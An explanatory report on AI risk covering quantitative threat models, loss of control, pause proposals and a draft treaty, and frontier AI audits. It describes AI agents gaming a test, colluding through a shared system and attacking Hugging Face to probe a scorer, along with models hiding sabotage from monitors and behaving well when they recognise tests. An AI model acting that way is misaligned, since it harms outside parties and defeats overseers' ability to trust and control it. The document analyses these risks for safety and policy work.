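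Halstead and Righetti's results are similarly uncertain. They estimate that if AI crossed their threshold and nothing restricted its use, expected damage from the first major worm would rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The top of their 90% ranges is ten to a hundred times the bottom. Under the same conditions, the median expert gave a 41% chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026, and the median superforecaster gave 15%. Their baseline estimates were about 12% and 5%, so both groups thought that crossing the threshold would multiply the chance by three or slightly more. They disagreed mostly about how likely such a worm was to begin with.

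### Making the safety case

A risk estimate becomes part of a safety case when somebody uses it to support a claim. In the invented example, the developer might argue that its model is safe enough to release because it adds no more than $15 million a year to losses from extortion. The developer would have to show that the 20 groups make up nearly all the threat, that AI would add about $28 million without a safeguard, and that the safeguard halves that amount. A critic could then challenge one of these claims instead of arguing about whether the model is safe in general.

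Small doubts about each claim add up, as they do with MIRI's three premises. A developer that is 99% sure of each of ten independent claims can be only about 90% sure that all ten are true (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). Murray and colleagues describe this as a known difficulty in quantifying safety cases.

The simplest safety case is that the model isn't capable of causing the harm. Developers were in effect relying on this argument in early 2025. Painter expected it to become harder to make, partly because of how AI models did on a set of AI research tasks that METR had designed to take skilled people eight hours. The models already did about as well on them as people do in the first two hours.

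A year later, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the work of its entry-level researchers. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). The staff may well be right, but outsiders can't repeat their judgement as they could a test.

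Once a model is capable of causing the harm, the developer has to argue that safeguards will prevent it. If the danger comes from the model itself, the developer can also argue that the model would not try to cause the harm.

### Loss of control

Many people who use the doomer framing worry most about losing control of AI, and threat analysis is weaker at nearly every step when applied to this fear. Even the harm is hard to define. Some researchers use "loss of control" to mean a temporary departure from intended behaviour, and others use it to mean the permanent end of human oversight. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition that a company could apply to itself, in which control is lost when people can no longer reliably limit, inspect, reverse or stop the changes AI makes to the company's systems in time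 to prevent serious harm.

In a loss-of-control scenario, the model is the actor, so an analyst needs to know how often it would try to escape control. Carlucci and colleagues consider existing tests too immature to estimate this. Cybersecurity analysts have a shared catalogue of attack stages, based on decades of incidents, but there isn't one for loss of control. Analysts also can't compare the risk with and without AI, because it doesn't exist without AI.

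The lack of catastrophic cases so far isn't very reassuring. Even if AI agents had worked inside companies for three years without a catastrophe, that record alone could not rule out a yearly chance of catastrophe as high as 63% at 95% confidence. At that rate, three safe years in a row would still happen about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Next year's models will also differ from the ones that produced the record.

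The four-part calculation still gives an answer, but we can learn little from it because the inputs are so uncertain. Suppose a company gives its AI a million sensitive tasks a year, the AI attempts sabotage in one of every 100,000, and monitors catch 90% of the attempts. Then one attempt a year gets through. If the AI instead attempts sabotage in one of every 1,000 tasks, 100 get through. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, and the damage from one success could be anything from a few hours of lost work to human extinction.

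Multiplying the inputs may also be wrong, because every copy of a model has the same flaws, whereas twenty criminal groups make their decisions separately. Monitors that catch 90% of clumsy attempts in a test may catch far fewer if the model hides its attempts carefully.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) partly makes up for the missing history with a score meant to predict failures before they occur. The researchers tested 13 leading models in 20 contained scenarios that simulated ways of losing control. Models with higher scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84 (1 would be perfect). This is a strong result for ranking models by how they behave in such tests, but 13 models is a small sample, and the result doesn't measure how likely a real catastrophe is.

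Carlucci and colleagues examined who is able to stop what, without estimating probabilities. They took methods from older safety-critical industries, where engineers know that an accident can happen even though no single part has failed, and applied them to a typical AI company as described in public documents. They found someone with the authority to expand a model's use temporarily before an audit, but nobody with matching authority to cut it back. They also asked whether monitoring with a 30-minute delay is fast enough, given how quickly agents act. Companies may have good answers that they haven't published, and other analysts might find different gaps. But a company can fix such a gap without knowing how likely it is to cause a disaster.

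Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to commit sabotage, and breaks that argument into smaller claims, for instance about how earlier models behaved and whether tests had found dangerous goals. In a separate report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic called the overall risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible".

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 later in the year, it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. It said recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. So evidence can change these ratings, but without numbers a reader can't tell how much riskier "low" is than "very low".

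### Threats that nobody listed

Analysts can only estimate the threats that somebody has thought of. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to set out the field's unsolved problems. It explains that the classic methods from nuclear power and aviation assume that engineers can identify most possible failures in advance. This works for a machine with well-understood parts, but much less well for general-purpose AI used in open-ended settings.

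SaferAI's models have this gap too. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they favoured attacks that were common in the past. Models like theirs normally include a term for paths to harm that nobody has listed, but they set it to zero for simplicity, in effect assuming that no such paths exist. They think this may be justified because new kinds of attack probably make up a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That defence is reasonable for ransomware but weak for human extinction, where one unlisted path would be enough and MIRI expects many.

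Some safeguards cover threats that nobody has listed. For example, strong security around a model's weights helps protect against any plan that begins with stealing them, whatever the thief intends to do next.

Making a list can also turn up dangers that people overlooked. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, the first systematic attempt to estimate the probability of reactor accidents. Regulators had concentrated on catastrophic failures, but the study found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk. Four years later, a series of such events led to the accident at Three Mile Island. SaferAI uses this history to argue that even flawed estimates are worth making. But people designed those reactors part by part and understood them better than anyone understands a large AI model.

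### Numbers built on guesses

A figure like $48 million looks like a measurement even if every input is a guess. Answers can also depend heavily on the question. In Halstead and Righetti's survey, the experts' estimates of the chance of a very large worm implied about $2.4 billion in damage a year without further progress in AI. When the experts were asked about damage from all worms, the median expert's answers came to about $15 billion. The largest worms should account for most of the damage, so smaller ones can't easily explain the gap. Halstead and Righetti consider the higher figure implausible.

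The respondents also seem to have misjudged when AI would cross the threshold. Their median forecasts fell between 2029 and 2032. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had produced 181 working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser. An earlier model had managed two in several hundred attempts. Halstead and Righetti now find it hard to rule out that a model at this level, with no safeguards, would already cross the threshold.

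A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* doubts that splitting the question into steps makes the answer more accurate. If experts agree on every step but disagree on the total, they must disagree with how the model combines the steps, and the calculation doesn't show that disagreement. The commenter would ask experts about the total directly, since they can allow for things the model leaves out. The invented example, for instance, leaves out an obvious effect of the success rate rising from 5% to 8%. Extortion pays better, so groups will probably try more often and companies will spend more on defence.

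SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that a single total would not show where the risk comes from. It admitted that it doesn't know whether the extra accuracy remains once the steps are combined. To test whether experts notice bad inputs, the team falsified three of a model's twelve probabilities before sending it to a reviewer, who objected to all three. The test involved only one person, but it suggests that experts can catch mistakes when the inputs are written down.

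Halstead and Righetti present their figures as order-of-magnitude guides, which are precise enough for some decisions. A safeguard that costs $1 million a year and would prevent losses of $5 million to $50 million is worth buying at either end of the range. If it cost $20 million, the decision would depend on numbers that experts can't agree on.

### Who decides how much risk is tolerable

Even with a perfect estimate, the developer in the invented example would not know whether $14 million a year in extra losses is acceptable. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis, thought that in a democracy the technical expert's job ends with estimating the risk. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argue that AI companies and safety organisations have also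 taken over deciding what risk is acceptable. They say these organisations use a supposed arms race with China and speculative "existential" risks to justify lower safety standards, especially for military AI. They also accuse the organisations of borrowing engineering terms such as "safety case" while dropping the strict requirements behind them.

Some other industries have explicit risk limits. US aviation rules require that failures which would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Starr recommended that nuclear power cause at most about one death a year for every 10,000 people.

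Such limits are hard to transfer to catastrophic AI risk. If AI had a one-in-10,000 chance each year of killing everyone, each person's risk would be at Starr's maximum. Over a century, the chance of human extinction would reach about 1%, which many people would find intolerable. Starr distinguished the risk to an individual from the risk of one event that kills many people, and thought that democracies weigh both.

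Threat analysis at least separates the estimate of harm from the limit on how much harm is acceptable. Someone can accept that the safeguard leaves $34 million in losses and still say that this is too much. But so far the law gives developers a lot of freedom in how they make the estimate. Jackson and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 call for assessments of severe risks but largely leave the method open. The EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term. A developer that also sets its own limit can therefore choose both how to measure the risk and how much of it to accept.

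## What would a pause require, and would it hold?

In June 2026, Anthropic said that a worldwide slowdown in frontier AI would "likely be a good thing", but that if one company stopped alone, its rivals would race ahead. The headline of The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026) overstates the request. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026), the company wanted developers to have a way to slow down or stop if AI systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage the risks. CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) reports that, for Anthropic, a pause would work only if several major companies in several countries, most notably the US and China, stopped at the same time under rules that everyone could verify.

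Anyone who proposes a pause has to decide what stops, whom the pause binds, what starts it, how outsiders check compliance, and what ends it. Two people who support "a pause" can disagree on all five.

### What stops, for whom and when

Most proposals would stop companies from training new models but let them keep running the ones people already use. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, a supporter of a pause has to explain this to an opponent who keeps answering as if only the US would stop. The supporter would rather discuss better objections, such as that China might refuse, or might agree and then secretly cheat.

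A halt in training can leave research unaffected. In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay very substantial. He writes that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

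In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) estimates that such a delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if the company's other research continues. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Both men could be right, because a six-week delay could make Anthropic lose nearly half of a three-month lead while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives. The delay also gave the company six more weeks to work on security, one of its stated aims.

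The size of these leads also limits what a national ban could achieve. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the US halted, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

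| | What starts it | Who carries on | How others check | Time before someone else reaches the halted frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One company's halt** | A decision by its management | Every rival | The company's word, or evaluators it lets in | A few months at most |
| **Halt among leading US companies** | A deal between a few companies | Smaller and foreign developers | Outside inspectors, or the companies inspect each other | 6 to 12 months, less if a smaller US company catches up |
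| **US national ban** | A law | Foreign developers | Government inspectors and legal penalties | 6 to 12 months |
| **Treaty** | An agreement that includes the US and China | States outside it and secret projects | Chip registers, inspectors and intelligence agencies | A couple of years without worldwide enforcement, possibly decades with it |

A pause can begin immediately or wait for a trigger, as in Painter's if-then commitments. The attraction of waiting is that later AI could do much more of the safety research during the pause. Scher and colleagues want to stop early because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, governments also have to control how people use it, which takes far more intrusive checks than controlling training.

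Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, puts most weight on having the option to stop, which he calls "building the brakes". He works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. Some people reject all restraint yet admit that humanity's survival might require it. Carlsmith thinks they are in effect saying that "our plan is to die" if it does.

### MIRI's draft treaty

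Scher and colleagues work at MIRI, and their agreement is the treaty in the last row of the table, written out article by article. They describe its numbers as best guesses that negotiators would have to revise. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs, and sets these limits:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
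| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports its code and data in advance and uses only approved methods. US and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing. |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The ban would start below the 2025 frontier. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the limit. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit computation and leave a margin for error. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses computing limits for a related reason. Ideally, an international body might approve a safety case before dangerous work went ahead, but the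 science of AI safety is too undeveloped for anyone to say how that would work.

By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models already exceeded the limit. Many have published weights, so no government could stop people from using them. The separate limit on further training is meant to stop people from greatly improving them.

To enforce the limits, governments would track chips, measuring computing power in units of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, consolidate them and hand over a register, which they would then update at least every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. The owner of an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could reach the lower limit of 10²² operations in about a week,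 but would need about two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴.

New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. But China's own supply chain is growing and would need monitoring too.

The treaty also restricts research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many sites, and more efficient AI chips. Work on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but that limiting computing power alone would fail as methods improved. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them and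 keep track of where they work.

The US and China would run the agreement through an executive council. They would be its only members at first, and each would have a veto. Countries that stayed outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips. If anyone still tried to build superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means. A government might therefore face such action under a treaty it had never signed. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this did not exist in 2025.

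They also accept that a government could abuse its powers to track researchers and monitor computing, but they consider the present course more dangerous because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. Carlsmith is less comfortable with this trade-off. His main worries are that international restraint tends to concentrate power and, if done unwisely, could cede ground to authoritarian states.

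### Catching a secret project

Inspectors would have two jobs. They would have to check that known data centres were doing what their owners declared, and that nobody was hiding others. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways, or layers, to do this:

- security features inside the chips that record what they do
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
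- sensors that measure things such as power use, to show whether the declared work accounts for all of it
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary spying by national intelligence agencies

The methods that rely on people could start fairly soon. Baker and colleagues expect the three technical methods to be open to cheating until researchers make substantial progress, although they found a plausible approach to every problem they identified. In the meantime, the draft treaty would put inspectors in the data centres and require owners to switch off any chips that nobody could adequately verify.

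Suppose each layer has a 50% chance of exposing a secret project. If the layers work independently, the project has a 12.5% chance of escaping the three that rely on people, and about a 1.6% chance of escaping all six. But the layers that rely on people may fail together, because engineers who are too afraid of their state to call a whistleblower line will probably also lie in interviews.

The treaty also requires governments to find clusters of 17 chips, whereas Baker and colleagues set out to detect projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and say the search may become quite difficult below 100.

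Someone could exploit this by connecting eight clusters of 16 chips in different cities. Each would be legal on its own, and together they would cost about $4 million. If the links between them caused no delay, they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three months. The treaty forbids this, since it counts chips that work together as a single cluster, but inspectors would still have to detect it. A run a hundred times larger would be harder to hide, because finishing it in a year would take about 3,200 chips costing $100 million. So the treaty would be better at stopping a secret project at the frontier than one just over its limit.

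### Better algorithms

That advantage shrinks as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If this continued during a pause, then after a little over four years, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take less than 10²², and nobody would have to report it. After five years, 16 H100s could train it in about three days. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, gave roughly two years' worth of improvement.

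This is why the treaty restricts research, and Carlsmith explains why those restrictions would be the hardest part to enforce. Governments can count chips, but developing a new algorithm may take only a few people and a modest computer. As algorithms improve, any chips that inspectors miss also become more dangerous.

A newer difficulty is that AI can do some of the research. When Scher and colleagues wrote the treaty, they thought it was not obvious that existing models could contribute much towards superintelligence, so they allowed companies to keep running them. By November 2026, Amodei thought AI might soon be able to build its own successor without human help, and he proposed a waiting period before companies use a new model to improve the next. If models can do research that the treaty forbids, inspectors have to know what the models in a data centre are working on and whether anyone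 is training a new one. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how hard that would be.

### Starting again

Carlsmith calls halting all progress "red-lighting" and approving the next step "green-lighting". He expects green-lighting to be difficult for an international body, because countries might have to share secret algorithms so that others could judge whether a new model was safe. Governments could agree to stop now and work out how to approve new models later, but if some progress continued despite the halt, they might need an approval process quite soon.

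Ending a pause could also bring a sudden jump in AI capabilities. A contributor to *ai pause will likely backfire*, an older debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that progress may partly catch up with its earlier trend, so that powerful AI arrives later but people have less time to deal with it at the critical stage. If a two-year pause stops only large training runs, while the world's stock of AI chips doubles each year and algorithms improve threefold each year, developers can restart with 36 times as much effective computing power (2² × 3²).

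MIRI's treaty would reduce the jump by restricting algorithm research and allowing governments to cap chip production. Governments could also raise the training limit in small steps. A halt by one company has none of these protections. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers the idea of a pause fraught, because halting progress and resuming it later in a worse position looks like a blunder.

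Other critics fear that development would never restart. wolajacy, who expects a pause to become an AI winter, thinks only investment and the steady improvement of computer chips drive AI forward. If investors leave, only chip improvement remains, and it is the slower of the two. KatjaGrace replies that forever is a long time, and that people are unlikely to forget about a technology with such large benefits. She sees no reason to trust today's society with the decision more than a future one.

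The treaty partly supports the critics on this point. Its drafters suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success, experts agree that the methods work, and governments have strong controls on misuse. But both the US and China would have to consent to raising the limits, so either could prolong the pause for reasons unrelated to safety. The treaty might also end too early if leaders suspected a secret project elsewhere and decided that building superintelligence themselves was the smaller risk.

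### The dispute over stopping alone

With no treaty in prospect, people who worry about AI have argued over what a careful company should do. In autumn 2026, Alexander published *Against SURA* on the forum LessWrong. SURA is his name for the strategy "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", which holds that companies that take the danger seriously should stop even if they expect others to keep racing, that their employees should quit, and that countries should restrict AI without waiting for their rivals. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that September is the kind of act in dispute.

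Alexander also supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A. But he thinks it probably won't happen, and that much of humanity's chance of survival lies in Plan C, his name for everything else. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). In his account, the careful companies build as large a lead as they can. When AI is about to become really dangerous, they agree on a pause among themselves, put all their effort into making one system safe, and release it just before less careful companies catch up. A careful company that stops now gives up the lead this plan depends on.

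Decker (2026) agrees in *Three Points About AI Safety*. Companies reduce risk by monitoring their models more closely and delaying when something looks wrong, and he thinks they can do this only if they are ahead. If the leaders paused, the others would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, but Decker says his views are independent. He also thinks AI has no realistic path to killing everyone for at least three years. If so, a lead in 2026 matters only to the extent that it lasts that long, and leads seem to be short, judging by Amodei's figures.

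Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that Alexander attacks a weak version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a company announces that it has stopped frontier training runs, and perhaps smaller experiments aimed at new capabilities. It defines the halt to suit its own teams and moves staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If nobody else pauses, it resumes training. Lifland similarly recommends that the US pause AI research and development as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, try very hard to negotiate, and resume only if the talks fail.

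A company could instead promise to stop once its rivals do, which avoids giving up its lead for nothing. Irving thinks it is a mistake to assume that companies will find this easier. To keep the promise, a company has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing, and companies rarely do that. His own plan has a milder form of the problem, because the company must decide when to give up on the others. It could set a date in advance, but then its rivals could wait for that date to pass.

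Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thinks the practical gap between the two sides is smaller than it looks. He agrees with Alexander that people should prepare for a world without a global pause, and that extreme forms of SURA could do harm in that world. But he expects reasonable forms to help with or without a pause, partly because people who quit and explain why draw attention to the danger. In Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander believes SURA hurts even the chances of a global pause.

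Buterin objects to the reasoning behind Plan C. He argues that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way, a principle he credits to Alexander's own earlier essays. Plan C fails this test because every company can tell itself that it is the responsible one and must stay ahead.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes at length a reply in which Alexander says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. If both fail, he does not think the better side should surrender. He would not ask Ukrainian soldiers to desert on the grounds that war is evil, or a country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace prefers to compare the careful company to a militia that plans to overthrow the Mexican government before the drug cartels can, and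 promises to restore democracy afterwards.

Pace's analogy fits better if the careful company's own AI could cause the catastrophe, and Alexander's if the danger comes mainly from the company's rivals. We can't tell from the analogies which is true, but a simple calculation shows how much it matters.

### The decision in numbers

Let *a* be the risk of catastrophe if the careful company continues, *b* the risk if it stops and the others race on, and *c* the risk if its halt leads to a general pause. If *p* is the chance that the others follow, the risk after stopping is *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *b*. This is lower than *a* when

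*p* > (*b* − *a*) / (*b* − *c*)

With invented values of 10% for *a*, 15% for *b* and 5% for *c*, stopping lowers the risk if the chance that others follow is above one half (5 ÷ 10). Stopping lowers the risk from 10% to 8% if that chance is 70%, but raises it to 13% if the chance is 20%.

| Assumption | *a* | *b* | *c* | Chance of others following that justifies a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10% | 15% | 5% | Above 50% |
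| The careful company's lead matters more | 10% | 20% | 5% | Above 67% |
| The company can resume after losing little ground | 10% | 11% | 5% | Above 17% |
| The careful company is hardly safer than its rivals | 14% | 15% | 5% | Above 10% |
| The general pause leaks or ends in a sudden jump | 10% | 15% | 9% | Above 83% |
| The careful company was speeding up the whole race | 10% | 9% | 5% | Any chance, even zero |

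Alexander and Decker think *b* is well above *a*, because a lead gives a company time for safety work. Irving's plan brings *b* closer to *a* by letting the company resume. With a 20% chance that others follow, his halt lowers the risk slightly, to 9.8%, whereas the permanent halt in the starting example raises it to 13%. Pace's militia is a reason to think *a* is high whoever leads, and therefore close to *b*. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view of current methods would put both near 100%, in which case a halt makes sense even if the others are very unlikely to follow.

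The last row reflects another argument for SURA, that racing uses up time everyone needs. If the leader's discoveries and competitive pressure speed up its rivals, the race slows when the leader stops, and *b* can fall below *a*.

The objections to a treaty also matter here because they determine *c*. A pause that inspectors can't enforce, or that ends in a rush to train much larger models, may leave the world hardly safer than before. If *c* is as high as *a* and *b* is higher still, stopping unilaterally can't lower the risk, even if every rival is sure to follow.

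The sharpest disagreement is about *p*. A general pause might also happen if the careful company continued and campaigned for one, and *a* has to include that possibility. If the chance of this is 20%, the halt in the starting example has to raise the chance of a general pause to more than 50%, which is a lot to expect from one company. If Alexander is right that stopping alone makes a general pause less likely, and the halt also gives up a valuable lead, then halting is worse than continuing on both counts.

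Nobody has good evidence about how rivals would respond. Irving's limited halt would provide some, but if nobody followed, it would raise the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point in the table's example. That increase is small compared with the increase from giving up the race for good. If the catastrophe is human extinction, however, one point is still 82 million expected deaths.

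## What can an audit of an AI developer establish?

Many arguments for continuing to compete in AI development assume that some AI companies are more careful than others. Outsiders can rarely check this, because most of the evidence is inside the companies. An audit lets independent experts examine that evidence and publicly report what they find.

Suppose a developer claims that it monitors every AI agent its staff use. Its safety team can see almost everything, but the team works for a company that wants to release its next model on time. An outside tester of the public product doesn't have that conflict of interest, but can't see the internal agents. An auditor needs the tester's independence and nearly as much access as the safety team. The auditor could then compare a list of the agents running inside the company with the monitoring logs, and ask engineers about any agents missing from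 the logs.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) explain in detail how such audits might work. Several of them belong to organisations that already assess AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in audits being adopted. They want auditors to judge a company against a standard, which could be a law, industry best practice or the company's own policy. They wrote that nobody was carrying out such audits in full at the end of 2025. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and companies sometimes didn't name the evaluators they had used.

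### What an auditor would look at

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk:

- **Intentional misuse**, such as criminals using a model for cyberattacks or fraud
- **Unintended behaviour**, from an agent that deletes important files to one that escapes human control
- **Information security**, including theft of a model's weights or of customers' data
- **Emergent social phenomena**, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or psychosis that a chatbot encourages

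They compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered every incident except those that didn't involve frontier AI or didn't do very significant harm. Past incidents can't show whether the list covers new dangers, though. They also deliberately left broad changes to society off the list, so even a perfect audit would reveal little about the damage to the labour market that Amodei fears.

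An auditor can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the company's overall risk. The public chatbot may be well controlled while an internal research model has wider permissions and weaker safeguards. Soon after an audit, the company can change how a system behaves without changing the model, by switching on a new tool or loosening a filter. Parts that are safe on their own can also be harmful in combination, as when a model refuses a harmful request in one conversation but helps with harmless-looking pieces of it in several others. A company that protects its public service well may also store its model weights carelessly, and a thief could then run the model without any of the safeguards.

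Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Records of computing use could reveal a large training run that the developer hadn't disclosed. Auditors would also need internal risk assessments, incident reports, interviews with staff and a version of the model without its guardrails, to test what could happen if the guardrails failed.

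Companies worry that this much access would leak their secrets. Businesses considering a merger have the same problem, and often let a small separate team study confidential files in a closed environment. AI auditors could similarly work on company premises or on laptops that the company monitors. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should count the refusal against the company.

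### The four assurance levels

Two auditors can both report finding no problems after doing very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. They estimated costs and timing in January 2026, but they call the costs very uncertain, and their dates for the top two levels assume that heavy investment starts soon.

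| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could conclude | What the auditor could miss | Feasibility and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1, limited** | A few weeks with several versions of one system, plus some internal information | Standard tests found no sign that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that are hard to draw out, other models, any deliberate concealment | Possible now, for $300,000 to $600,000 |
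| **AAL-2, moderate** | Months, with partial access to the model's workings, internal documents, samples of logs and staff interviews | The company's own test results hold up, and it followed its release rules | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, for $1 million or more |
| **AAL-3, high** | Years, with full access to all models, continuous monitoring and the right to examine anything | No undeclared training run exceeded an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring system or involves several parties | Possibly early 2027, for several million dollars a year |
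| **AAL-4, very high** | Continuous, with tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several separate audit teams | The company kept to an agreed computing limit, even if it was trying to cheat | Entirely new ways to cheat, chips that someone altered before delivery | Possibly late 2027, for several million dollars a year |

How an auditor checks the developer's claim to monitor every agent depends on the assurance level. At AAL-1, the auditor largely relies on what the company says. At AAL-2, they check a sample. If five of the company's 1,000 internal projects are unmonitored and the auditor examines 50 at random, there is about a 77% chance that the sample contains none of the five (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). An AAL-3 auditor would watch the company's computing use as a whole, so an unmonitored project would be much harder to miss. At AAL-4, they would also assume that someone might have forged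 the records.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They describe AAL-3 as at least very difficult at present and AAL-4 as infeasible. The lower levels are best at catching mistakes and sloppiness, and a company determined to hide something could probably get past them.

### What a thousand clean tests can show

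Even when the company is honest and the auditor is skilled, the number of tests limits what an audit can establish about how often a model fails. Suppose a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once *p* is above about 0.3%. The auditor can say with 95% confidence that the model fails less than about 0.3% of the time, but a rate close to 0.3% would mean about 30,000 failures if people ran the model 10 million times.

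| Tests with no failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures this allows in 10 million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 30 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true number of failures could be zero. 1,000 tests may be plenty if a failure is a rude reply, but if one failure could kill many people, the auditor needs other evidence, such as evidence that a monitor would catch the failure and that staff could stop it in time.

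The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If the auditor wrote only 50 tests and ran each 20 times, and the model handles a given test the same way every time, the 1,000 results count as only 50 independent ones. The highest plausible rate is then about 6%.

A model that recognises tests weakens the result more. Suppose it recognises 900 of the 1,000 tests and behaves well in those because it recognises them. Only the other 100 show how it behaves when it doesn't detect a test, so the limit on its failure rate rises from 0.3% to 3%. If it recognises all 1,000, the tests put no limit on how often it will fail in ordinary use.

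### The attack on Hugging Face

Independence also fails when AI agents can influence one another, as OpenAI discovered in July 2026. It was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tests in which an AI must break into a piece of software through a particular flaw. The agent proves it has succeeded by submitting a hidden piece of data called a flag. An estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs accidentally can't be broken into in the intended way.

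OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software through the same internal system. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, noticed traces of other agents in that system and began leaving messages there. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this message board, and that about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Even a large number of tests of agents working alone would have been a poor guide to how the group behaved, since more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack took off quickly joined in.

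The investigation also changed the explanation for the attack. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first said that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test. In fact, they had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up the message board. They believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject flags obtained by cheating, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had.

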